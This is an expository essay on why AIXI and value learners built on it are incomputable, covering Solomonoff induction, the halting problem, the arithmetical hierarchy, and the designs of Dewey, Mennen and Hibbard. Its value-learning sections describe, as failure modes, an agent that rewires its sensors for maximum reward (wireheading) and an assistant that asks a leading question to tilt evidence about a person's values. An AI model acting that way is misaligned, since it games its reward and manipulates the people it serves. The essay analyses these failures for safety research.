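# Why AIXI-based value learning is incomputable and what that means for proposals built on it

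## AIXI and the degrees of incomputability

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that no computer can run. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict from experience with decision theory, which covers how to act once the possible outcomes have probabilities. The agent starts with no knowledge of the world it is in. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), still treats AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

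The defect matters beyond AIXI because other designs borrow its parts. These include value learners, agents that are uncertain what people want and treat their experience as evidence about it. Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, for example, replaces AIXI's reward with a set of candidate goals but keeps its way of predicting and planning. What we can salvage from such a design depends on which of its parts are incomputable and to what degree, because a computer can approach some incomputable quantities through successive approximations but not others.

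### The agent and its environment

The agent works in cycles. In each cycle it acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. In chess they might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. In the simplest version, the agent has a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles and aims to collect as much reward as possible over that lifetime.

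The environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. The next percept may depend on something the agent did ten thousand cycles ago. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that research on learning from reward usually assumes the latest percept and action contain everything relevant to the next percept. AIXI does not assume this, and its environments may contain traps from which the agent can never recover.

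The most convenient way to describe an environment is as a program that takes the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Chance adds nothing essentially new, because a world with coin tosses is an average over deterministic programs, one for each way the tosses could fall. AIXI therefore starts only from the assumption that some program produces its percepts. This is a weak assumption about physics, since Leike points out that quantum mechanics and general relativity, as they stand, are computable theories, and that no evidence suggests the universe is otherwise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the assumption does exclude worlds containing a second AIXI, because AIXI is not a program.

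### Weighting programs by length

Infinitely many programs reproduce any finite history but continue it differently, so an agent that considers them all needs starting weights. In 1964, Solomonoff proposed giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ. A ten-bit program gets 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight.

This builds in a preference for simplicity. Solomonoff's probability for a string of symbols is also the chance that a computer's output begins with that string when coin tosses determine each bit of its program. The chance that the tosses produce a particular ten-bit program is 1/1024.

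The choice of reference machine fixes the programming language, which determines which programs are short. Any universal computer can simulate any other by running an interpreter, so changing the machine alters the weights by at most a constant factor. Defenders of the theory often treat this factor as harmless. Sterkenburg (2026) is more cautious in *Solomonoff Induction*, noting that for any given sequence, one can choose two machines that assign it probabilities with an arbitrarily large ratio.

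A program can also print three percepts and then compute forever without printing a fourth. Because of such programs, the probabilities of a string's continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Suppose programs with a total weight of 1/2 print the string *x*. Of these, programs with weight 1/4 go on to print 0, programs with weight 1/8 go on to print 1, and programs with the remaining 1/8 print nothing more. The two continuations add up to 3/8, which is less than the 1/2 for *x*. An ordinary probability measure doesn't allow this shortfall, so the weights define a semimeasure, which does.

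A computer can list all programs, but it cannot list exactly those that never freeze, so a complete list has to include some that freeze and therefore leak probability. Some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends, which for the agent would amount to death. Sterkenburg regards the leak as primarily a formal necessity, which is reasonable because anyone who wanted to include the end of the world could encode it as an ordinary observation.

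The universal mixture is the weighted average of all environments that a computer can approximate from below (a phrase explained further on), leaky ones included. In symbols,

$$\xi(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(\text{percepts} \mid \text{actions}),$$

where ν runs over the environments and the weights *w* are positive, add up to at most one, and favour simple environments. Its strength comes from one inequality. Since every term in the sum is nonnegative, the mixture never gives a string of percepts less than *w* times the probability that the true environment gives it. Measure prediction error in bits, charging a predictor −log₂ *p* whenever something happens to which it gave probability *p*. Then if the true environment has weight 1/1024, the mixture pays at most ten bits more than a predictor that knew the truth from the start. That is ten bits in total,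 however long the sequence runs.

### The action rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the agent out in one line. In cycle *k* of a life of *m* cycles, AIXI's action is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from the right. *U* is the reference machine, *q* is a program and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The last sum is over the programs that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, print exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. The early part of that string is the past, and the rest is one possible future. The total weight of these programs measures how probable that future is. In this formula, learning consists only of removing programs that contradict the past from the sum.

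The square bracket holds the reward the agent would collect along that future, from now to the end. To its left, maximising and summing alternate. In the final cycle, the agent takes the best action (a max) without knowing which percept will follow (a weighted sum). The choice one cycle earlier takes the final cycle's plan as given, and so on back to the present. The order matters because a later action may depend on percepts that arrive before it. The "arg" at the front means that the rule returns the best action rather than its value.

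A small case shows the rule at work. Suppose only two programs fit the history and the agent has two actions, A and B. Under the shorter program, two bits long, A pays 0.4 every time and B pays nothing. Under the longer one, three bits long, A also pays 0.4 but B pays 1. The weights are 1/4 and 1/8. (Real programs are much longer, but only the ratio counts.)

With one cycle left, A is worth (1/4 + 1/8) × 0.4 = 0.15 and B is worth 1/8 × 1 = 0.125, so the agent takes A.

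With two cycles left, the agent chooses B instead of A. If it starts with A, it learns nothing, since both programs give a reward of 0.4, so it plays A again and the plan's value is 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.3. If it starts with B, the reward reveals which program is running. After a reward of 0, it switches to A and ends with a total of 0.4. After a reward of 1, it plays B again and ends with a total of 2. This plan's value is higher, at 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/8 × 2 = 0.35. (Dividing both values by the total weight, 3/8, gives expected rewards of 0.8 and about 0.93 without changing their order.) The formula has no term for curiosity. The agent tries the action with the lower immediate expected reward because it can use the information in the next cycle.

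These calculations need only school arithmetic. The hard part is justifying the opening assumption that only two programs fit the history, because that requires determining whether each possible program fits.

### The halting problem

Running a program doesn't always reveal what it will print, because a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may be about to print something or may be stuck forever. Telling these cases apart is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose there were such a program, H. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when run on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever".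 When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

A proof can still settle whether a particular program stops. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out, is equivalent to an inequality that a simple program can check for one whole number after another, stopping at the first failure. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether that program would ever stop. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, had proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. The program therefore runs forever, which nobody could have learned by running it, but the proof doesn't supply a method for settling other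 searches.

This search can be added to the example with actions A and B through a third program, three bits long, that also fits the history. Under this program, A still gives a reward of 0.4, while B starts the search and gives a reward of 1 if the search ever finds a failure. With one cycle left, A has a value of (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) × 0.4 = 0.2. B has a value of 0.125 if the search runs forever and 0.25 if it ends, so A is the right action in the first case and B in the second.

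An agent could estimate these values by running the programs. Its estimate for B becomes 0.125 once the three-bit program that gives its reward immediately has printed that reward, and stays there, so the agent prefers A. The estimate is exactly right from then on, but without the proof, the agent could never have ruled out that the next step of the search would raise B to 0.25 and reverse the decision. With a different search, that jump might come after a trillion steps. The estimate converges to the true value in both cases, but the agent has no bound on the remaining error, and more running time does not supply one.

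### Grades of computability

A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any requested accuracy and then halt. The digits of π are computable. As Leike and Hutter (2015) remark in *On the Computability of AIXI*, perfect chess is also computable, since a program can in principle work through every line of play to its end.

Quantities in the next weaker grade are approximable from below, or lower semicomputable. This means a program can produce a series of estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value. B's value in the example is of this kind. So is Solomonoff's probability for a string, which can be approximated by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and adding 2^−ℓ whenever a program of length ℓ finishes printing the string. The universal mixture works the same way, with the agent's actions as an extra input. Each estimate is a guaranteed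 minimum, but there is no guaranteed maximum because a short program that is still running may yet finish.

Weaker again is limit computability. The estimates may now rise and fall before they settle, and no signal marks the moment when they have settled. An agent slips down to this grade as soon as it turns the mixture into a prediction. Suppose it has seen *x* and wants the chance that 1 comes next. That is the weight of the programs that print *x* followed by 1, divided by the weight of the programs that print *x*. Both totals can only rise, but their ratio can go either way:

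| Latest program to finish | Weight for *x* then 1 | Weight for *x* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| two bits, prints *x* then 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| three bits, prints *x* then 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.67 |
| three bits, prints *x* then 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the general point that a function that can be approximated from below often no longer can be once it is updated on evidence. The proof that no cleverer method avoids this is part of the account of the agent's predictions.

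Leike and Hutter compare limit computability to an anytime algorithm, which a user can interrupt at any moment for a provisional answer. That answer is close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but they note that "we do not know" whether it has. They hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ideal that no ordinary computer can even approach would be useless for practical research.

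Sterkenburg thinks this is too optimistic. A predictor has to output a number, so something must determine when to stop refining the estimate. If a computable rule determines it, the predictor is an ordinary computable one and loses Solomonoff's guarantee of eventual success on every computable pattern. If no computable rule does, a computer cannot carry out the method. This seems to rule out running the approximation while keeping the guarantee. A stopped estimate may still predict well in a particular setting, but the case for it then has to rest on facts about that setting.

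If a quantity is not limit computable, no algorithm can converge to its value, however long it runs. Computing such a quantity requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any given program halts. Some quantities require an even stronger oracle.

### The level notation

Logicians rank these yes-or-no questions in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many alternating quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all") must come before a condition that a computer can check. A question is in Sigma-*n* if it can be written with *n* alternating quantifiers starting with "there exists", in Pi-*n* if it can be written with *n* starting with "for all", and in Delta-*n* if it can be written both ways. "Does this program halt?" is in Sigma-1 because it means that there exists a step at which the program stops. "Does it run forever?" is in Pi-1 because it means that for all steps the program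 has not yet stopped. "Does it halt on every input?" is in Pi-2 because it means that for all inputs there exists a step at which the program stops.

The scheme classifies a quantity by the question "is it greater than *q*?", asked for each fraction *q*. Computable quantities are Delta-1, those approximable from below are Sigma-1, and limit-computable ones are Delta-2. For each Delta level, the table gives a plain question and the agent that Leike and Hutter show is no higher than that level. In the table, "near-optimal" means epsilon-optimal, so the agent's expected value is always within a fixed small amount, epsilon, of the best achievable.

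| Level | A question at this level | An agent no higher than this level |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-1 | Does this program halt within a million steps? | Near-optimal agent in a known, computable environment |
| Delta-2 | Does program P halt while program Q runs forever? | Near-optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime |
| Delta-3 | Does P halt on every input while Q fails to halt on at least one? | Exactly optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime |
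| Delta-4 | Does P halt on all but finitely many inputs while Q fails on infinitely many? | Exactly optimal AIXI with an infinite lifetime, as Hutter first defined it |

We can answer the Delta-2 question, whether P halts and Q doesn't, with guesses that settle on the right answer without any signal that they have settled. We run P and Q side by side, starting with the guess "no". If P halts, we change the guess to "yes", and if Q ever halts, we change it to "no" for good. The guess changes at most twice and ends up correct. But while P has halted and Q is still running, the "yes" could still change, and if Q never halts, this procedure never confirms it.

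The agents' levels are upper bounds, so an agent's true level may be lower. For exactly optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove only Sigma-1 hardness, the level of the halting problem, and only for a specially chosen reference machine. Their results leave open whether this agent needs anything above Delta-2. In his 2012 survey, Hutter had called AIXI's actions limit computable without qualification, but Leike and Hutter establish this only for near-optimal versions. The extra levels for exact optimality and long lifetimes come from how the agent chooses between actions, and prediction alone does not explain them.

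### Incomputable, slow and undecidable

Discussions of AIXI and safety often run together three complaints that have different causes and different remedies.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable for every choice of reference machine. This is a logical limit that no gain in speed or memory can remove. They grant that for any fixed lifetime, say a hundred cycles, some program prints the correct policy, because the agent can meet only finitely many histories and its whole policy is a finite table. Their result is that no single program can take the lifetime as input and return the correct policy.

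Being incomputable is different from being too slow to compute. Perfect chess is computable, but finding it by exhaustive search is hopeless in practice. Faster hardware and better algorithms help with that kind of problem, as does accepting good moves instead of perfect ones. Genewein and colleagues list the limits that even a superintelligent system would face, and they put the limits of practical computation and the halting problem in separate entries. Some variants of AIXI are computable but too slow, such as Hutter's AIXI*tl*, which caps computing time and program length and is still intractable. The two problems are easy to confuse because approximations to AIXI do improve with more computing power, but nobody can measure how far they remain from AIXI itself.

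The claim that no one can decide whether a program is safe rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no general method can take an arbitrary program and correctly answer a question about what that program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. "Does it ever issue a harmful command?" is such a question, once somebody has defined harm precisely. But the theorem rules out only a single method for all programs and does not make the safety of a particular program unknowable, just as Turing's result did not stop Alpöge from settling the search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. Engineers who write a program together with a proof of its properties do not need the general method. The theorem is also not specific to AIXI, since it covers programs that run on a laptop. A designer who replaces AIXI with a fast, computable substitute has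 dealt with incomputability and slowness, but still has to show that the substitute is safe.

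## How value learning is added to AIXI

AIXI's goal is set from outside, through the rewards in its percepts. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) keeps AIXI's way of choosing actions but changes what the agent maximises. The paper starts with an agent that maximises reward, then describes one that maximises a fixed utility function, and ends with the value learner, for which the correct utility function is uncertain. Here, a utility function assigns a number to a complete history of the agent's actions and percepts.

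### Three agents

Write *h*<sub><*k*</sub> for the history before cycle *k*, and *h* for a complete history of *m* cycles that continues it. The reward maximiser is AIXI in shorter notation:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]$$

Here *P*₁ is the probability of each possible future after a given action, and the formula averages the reward over these futures. A complete history includes the agent's own later actions, so *P*₁ also depends on what the agent is expected to do. As in AIXI's longer formula, the agent is assumed to choose the best action in every later cycle. The other two agents need the same assumption.

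Dewey objects that this agent's goal is reward, while people's goals are things like health or winning a game. Designers can try to ensure that reward arrives only when people get what they want, but the agent still pursues reward, and any easier way to get the same reward is at least as good for it. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess player that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win. A sufficiently intelligent one will notice that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board, which is called wireheading. They explain that people use reward anyway because they only have to give it when they are satisfied with an outcome, without writing down what a good outcome is.

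The second agent replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function *U* that the designer has chosen in advance:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\,U(h)$$

The percepts no longer need to contain rewards. Since the history includes the agent's actions, the utility function *U* can give a low score to a history in which the agent rewired its own camera. But somebody has to write *U*, and the agent will find whatever that person forgot. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses an early proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a recogniser of happy faces and voices and have a machine maximise what it recognises. The highest score would go to a world full of animatronic figures that imitate happiness. Hibbard later accepted the criticism. Soares argues that forbidding animatronics doesn't help much, because the machine would still maximise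 the same count and would find another loophole.

Dewey's value learner therefore gets a whole pool of utility functions and a rule for judging between them:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

*P*₁, as before, gives the probability of each future if the agent takes a given action. *P*₂ gives the probability that a particular utility function is the right one, given a complete history. The agent scores each possible future with every utility function in the pool, weights the scores by *P*₂, and averages over futures as the other agents do.

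*P*₂ depends on the complete history *h*, including the part that hasn't happened yet. When the agent scores a possible future in which it learns something about what people want, it uses the knowledge it would have by then.

### Asking before acting

Suppose an assistant has to book a trip for someone who cares about either price or speed. The pool holds one utility function for each possibility, and the assistant gives price a probability of 0.7 and speed 0.3. It can book a coach, which is cheaper, or a flight, which is faster, or it can ask the person first. A booking has a utility of 1 if it matches what the person cares about and 0 if it doesn't. Asking reduces utility by 0.1 under both functions, because it takes up the person's time.

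| Action | Utility if price matters (0.7) | Utility if speed matters (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the first: book the coach | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Serve the second: book the flight | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ask first, then book to match the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the last row, *P*₁ gives the probability of each answer the person might give, and *P*₂ gives the probability of each utility function given the history. *P*₁ assigns 0.7 to "price" and 0.3 to "speed". In a history that contains the answer "price", *P*₂ gives the price function probability 1, and the assistant books the coach for a utility of 0.9. In a history that contains "speed", it books the flight, also for a utility of 0.9. The expected utility is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.9.

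Asking remains the best choice as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.3 and the answer is informative enough. If the person misspeaks one time in five, the assistant makes the right booking 80% of the time. After subtracting the penalty, asking is then worth 0.7, no more than booking the coach straight away.

An assistant that scored every future with today's probabilities would not ask. It would book the coach whatever the answer, so it would estimate the value of asking at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Soares also worries that such a system might remove its own learning component, since later lessons could steer it away from outcomes it now rates highly. Dewey's formula avoids this problem because the value learner scores each future using the evidence that future would contain.

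But it makes another one possible. Suppose the assistant can also ask a leading question, which costs only 0.05 and always produces the answer "price". If *P*₂ treats every answer as true, the assistant calculates a value of 0.95 and prefers the leading question to the honest one. The coach is still right only 70% of the time, so the real expected utility is 0.65. Everitt and Hutter describe the general pattern, in which agents that learn values from behaviour may tamper with the evidence to favour a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

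The fault is in *P*₂, and a simple check can detect it. The assistant's average future belief, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is, should equal its present belief. The honest question passes, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The leading question would raise the average to 1 before the person answers. Everitt and Hutter build a condition like this into their design, value reinforcement learning, which treats reward as evidence about the right utility function.

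### What Dewey leaves to the designer

The formula requires someone to supply three things: the beliefs *P*₁, the pool, and the rule *P*₂ for what counts as evidence. AIXI's universal mixture is a standard candidate for *P*₁, but Dewey offers no default for *P*₂. Dewey claims that a value learner can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided we tell it what constitutes evidence about that function. This is a large condition, and Everitt and Hutter count Dewey's proposal among those that are "speculative or vague".

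There is also a sense in which the value learner is nothing new. Once the pool and *P*₂ are in place, the inner sum gives exactly one number for each complete history:

$$\bar U(h)=\sum_U P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

So the value learner behaves just like the second agent with $\bar U$ as its fixed utility function. In the example, $\bar U$ is 0.7 for a history in which the assistant books the coach without asking and 0.9 for one in which it asks, hears "price" and books the coach. I think value learning can still be useful despite this equivalence, because the designer now has to say how evidence bears on values instead of listing the right score for every possible history, which may be easier.

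It is unclear how manageable value learning is. Most work on it tries to infer values from behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about far more than their actions can ever show. Many utility functions will fit everything a person has done but differ on situations the person has never faced. De Font-Reaulx suggests inferring some values from others, on the grounds that human values have a rational structure. For Dewey's agent, this would mean a *P*₂ that gives more weight to utility functions with that structure.

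Asking questions doesn't remove the difficulty either. The travel assistant only had to ask about price and speed, because nothing else could matter. Soares imagines a machine that asks its operators about wind patterns for a week, then about differences in elevation for another, and asks whether happy-looking people need to have brains only after the programmers have lost interest. A value learner does choose questions by their effect on expected utility, but it computes that effect from the pool and *P*₂. If these make wind as likely to matter as brains, the machine has no reason to ask about brains first. And if no function in the pool depends on whether people have brains, no answer can make the machine take that into account.

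### AIXI as a special case

An overview of value learning on LessWrong, a discussion forum where some of this work first appeared, describes Dewey's agent as comparable to AIXI. The two agents are identical for one choice of the pool of utility functions.

Suppose the pool contains a single utility function, *R*(*h*) = *r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ, the sum of all rewards in the history. *P*₂ then always gives it probability 1, so the inner sum in Dewey's formula reduces to *R*(*h*). Let *P*₁ come from the universal mixture, with later actions chosen to be the best available. The result differs from AIXI's formula in two ways, neither of which affects the choice of action. *R* includes the rewards from before cycle *k*, which are the same for every action still open to the agent. *P*₁ divides by the probability of the history so far, which multiplies the value of every action by the same positive number.

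Value learning is therefore at least as hard to compute as AIXI. Suppose a program could take any pool, any *P*₂ and any lifetime, and return the action of the value learner with AIXI's beliefs. Given the pool that contains only *R*, it would return AIXI's action. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can compute AIXI's action for every lifetime, so the program for value learners cannot exist either.

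The argument assumes that the program must handle any pool a designer supplies, so it doesn't show that every individual value learner is incomputable. For example, if the only function in the pool gives every history a score of zero, all actions are equally good, and a program that always picks the first one on the list is optimal. Less trivial restrictions might help too, but a designer who wants the agent to take into account the distant consequences of its actions will have trouble avoiding predictions about them.

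Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as initially uncertain about both the reward function and how its environment works. This does not make AIXI a value learner, because it reads each reward directly from its percepts and is uncertain only about which rewards will arrive. A value learner is also uncertain whether those rewards are the right ones, and its percepts may never resolve that uncertainty.

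### Utilities that refer to the world

Dewey's utility functions score what the agent did and perceived, so they must give two different worlds the same score if the agent's actions and percepts are the same in both. For example, the agent might see the same healthy pulse on a monitor whether a patient is recovering or is dying and someone has rigged the monitor.

Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) responds by letting the utility function look at the program that produces the percepts. Everything that happens in a world depends on the program it runs on and on the agent's actions, so Mennen defines utility over these two things. In AIXI's formula, the sum of rewards stands outside the sum over programs. Mennen moves it inside and then replaces it. With *e* for a percept,

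$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This changes AIXI's goal but keeps its planning and its weighting of programs by length. Mennen concludes that the agent has no incentive to wirehead, because a faked percept doesn't improve what happens in the program. That seems right if *U* is correct, but *U* now has to identify everything that happens in an arbitrary program and rate how desirable it is. The program's code may not label anything as a "patient". Soares calls a closely related difficulty ontology identification and illustrates it with a machine that values diamond, defined by the bonds between carbon atoms. If the machine adopts a better physics in which protons, neutrons and electrons are basic, it may no longer find any carbon atoms to count.

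An agent that lives forever may also put off acting forever. Mennen considers an agent that gets utility 1 − 1/*n* if it first presses a button in cycle *n*, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more cycle is always better, so the agent never presses the button and gets 0. Mennen rules out such cases by requiring that if two action sequences agree for long enough, their utilities are arbitrarily close. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* imposes a similar continuity condition in its more general treatment of AIXI with utilities over histories.

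Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addressed the problem of faked percepts a year before Mennen did. Its agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model's internal state. The designer writes a specification such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and an algorithm looks for the parts of the learned model that match it. The agent can't see the internal state directly, so it estimates the probability of each state from its history and uses those probabilities to average the utility.

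Hibbard analyzes a toy world with three binary variables, one of which has a 1% chance of flipping unexpectedly in each cycle. The agent can observe two of the variables and earns utility when its action matches the third, which is hidden. It can also replace its observations with values of its own choosing. Hibbard shows that the agent won't do this, because without real observations it would gradually lose track of the hidden variable, and guessing gives an expected utility of only 0.5. This protection comes from the agent's need for information. Hibbard acknowledges that it disappears in a world without chance, because an agent with an accurate model of such a world can predict the hidden variable without observing anything.

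Hibbard keeps AIXI's method of choosing actions by expected utility over future histories but changes the environment model. A computer cannot finish calculating AIXI's full set of programs consistent with the history, and a utility function that depended on that set would be no more practical. Hibbard therefore uses finite models, which make the utility function computable.

Neither Mennen nor Hibbard explains how an agent would find out what people value. Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from their behaviour. Everitt and Hutter class it as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain what someone does. Sezener draws on Solomonoff and Hutter, so the framework appears to take from AIXI the preference for simple hypotheses and apply it to explanations of a person.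 Such an estimate could serve as Dewey's *P*₂, but the agent would still need a *P*₁ and a way to plan.

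## Why the agent's predictions cannot be computed

A value learner with AIXI's beliefs must make predictions before it can weigh any values. The travel assistant, for instance, needed the probability that the person would answer "price". The example set this probability at 0.7, but AIXI's method derives it from every program that fits the history, and no computer can complete that calculation.

The difficulty doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so the easiest case to study is a predictor that takes no actions. It reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next symbol. It starts from Solomonoff's prior, usually written *M*, which gives each string the total weight of the programs whose output begins with that string.

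### Lower bounds without useful upper bounds

Each program found to print a string *x* raises the known lower bound on *M*(*x*). Sometimes a single construction gives lower bounds for any amount of data. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) constructs, for a statistical model that meets certain computability conditions, a single machine that generates data almost exactly as the model does. *M* therefore gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the model gives them.

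A computer can also calculate a crude upper bound by adding the weights of all programs that might still print *x*. But some of these programs will run forever without printing anything more, and their weights stay in the sum, so the gap between the two bounds never closes.

### A prediction that moves both ways

Suppose that three programs have printed the history so far. They are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. The first has gone on to print 0, the second has gone on to print 1, and the third is still running. Counting only the programs that have printed a next symbol, the probability of 0 is

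$$\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/8}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If the third program eventually prints 0, the probability rises to 9/13, or about 0.69. If it prints 1, the probability falls to 8/13, or about 0.62. If it never prints anything, the correct probability is 2/3.

Because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which of these will happen. The uncertainty in this example is small because the third program can only move the probability between 8/13 and 9/13. The real calculation has infinitely many undecided programs, including some that have not yet finished printing the history.

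More computing can make the estimate worse. Suppose the third program prints 1, which lowers the estimate from 2/3 to 8/13. Much later, a 4-bit program finishes printing the history and then prints 0, which raises the estimate back to 2/3. If no other program follows, 2/3 is the true value, so 8/13 was less accurate than the earlier estimate, although it took more programs into account.

### The diagonal argument

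This shows only that one method of calculation fails. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that rules out every other method. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence that works against its predictions. At each step, we calculate the probabilities the predictor assigns to the next symbol and add the symbol with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.

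Laplace's rule estimates the probability that the next symbol is 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the length of the string plus two. Suppose each symbol in a binary sequence is the one to which the rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to 0. Before any data, both symbols have probability 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the second symbol is 1. After 01 there is another tie, so the third is 0, and after 010 the probability of a 1 is 2/5, so the fourth is 1. The sequence continues as 010101…, and the rule never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2. *Algorithmic Probability* (Solomonoff, 2009) uses this sequence as an example of a very simple structure.

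A designer could add a rule that detects alternation. But the improved predictor is still computable, so the same construction produces a different sequence that defeats it. The sequence is always computable, because a program can print it by running the predictor as a subroutine. (A program cannot always confirm an exact tie, but it can always find a symbol with a probability of at most 0.51, which does nearly as much damage.)

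*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the argument to prove that *M* is incomputable. Suppose *M* were computable. Then some program would print the sequence built against it, and that sequence would have a positive weight in the mixture, say 1/1024. *M* would therefore give every opening of the sequence, however long, a probability of at least 1/1024. But each symbol gets a probability of at most 1/2, so the first eleven symbols together get at most 1/2048, which contradicts that bound.

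*M* avoids this problem because no program can generate a diagonal sequence against it. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff calls incomputability a desirable feature, since no computable predictor can find every regularity. Solomonoff also proved that if the shortest description of a data source is *k* bits long, the expected sum of *M*'s squared prediction errors is at most about 0.35*k*. For a 200-bit source, that is 70, however much data arrives. A computable predictor is wrong by at least one half on every symbol of its diagonal sequence, so its squared errors add up to at least 70 within 280 symbols and keep growing.

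Unlike *M* itself, *M*'s predictions cannot be approximated from below, as Leike and Hutter proved. Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose a program could produce rising estimates of the probability that the next symbol is 1. We could then start with a run of 1s and extend it until an estimate passes one half. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is computable and *M* learns every computable sequence. The estimates never fall, so the true probability is also above one half. We would then add a 0, then another run of 1s until an estimate passes one half again, then another 0, and so on.

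If a program could compute *M*'s predictions, a program could also print the whole sequence, so the predictions should converge on it. But before each of the infinitely many 0s, *M* assigns the wrong symbol a probability greater than one half. Therefore no program can compute *M*'s predictions, which are limit computable but not computable.

### Why silent programs stay in the mixture

No filter can fix this by removing all the programs that stop printing and no others. A time limit, for example, also removes programs that would have printed something later.

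No computer can list all the programs that print forever and no others. If one could, we could write a program whose first symbol is the opposite of the first listed program's first symbol, whose second symbol is the opposite of the second program's second symbol, and so on. This program would also print forever, since every program on the list eventually prints the symbol it needs. So it would be on the list somewhere, say in place 500, and its 500th symbol would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

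A designer can still list programs that are certain to keep printing, but the list will leave some out. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, does this with primitive-recursive programs, in which the number of times a loop will repeat is fixed before the loop starts. Such programs always finish, although they may take astronomically long. Leshem constructs a computable predictor whose average loss on any sequence is, in the long run, no worse than that of any primitive-recursive forecaster. A version of this predictor does better than all of them on one computable sequence, where its average loss falls to zero while every primitive-recursive forecaster is wrong half the time in the long run. But the predictor is computable too, so it fails on some other computable sequence.

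### Normalisation and endless output

If the silent programs have to stay, we can still choose how to treat the probability they leak. Suppose that, of the three programs from before, the 5-bit program never prints another symbol, the 2-bit program prints its 0 and 99 more symbols and then freezes, and the 3-bit program prints forever. The table gives the predictions for this example and the levels that Leike and Hutter establish for the full priors.

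| Version | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Level of a string's probability | Level of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prior | 8/13 | 4/13 | Sigma-1 | Delta-2 |
| Solomonoff's normalisation | 2/3 | 1/3 | Delta-2 | Delta-2 |
| Endless output only | 0 | 1 | Pi-2 | Delta-3 |
| Endless output only, normalised | 0 | 1 | Delta-3 | Delta-3 |

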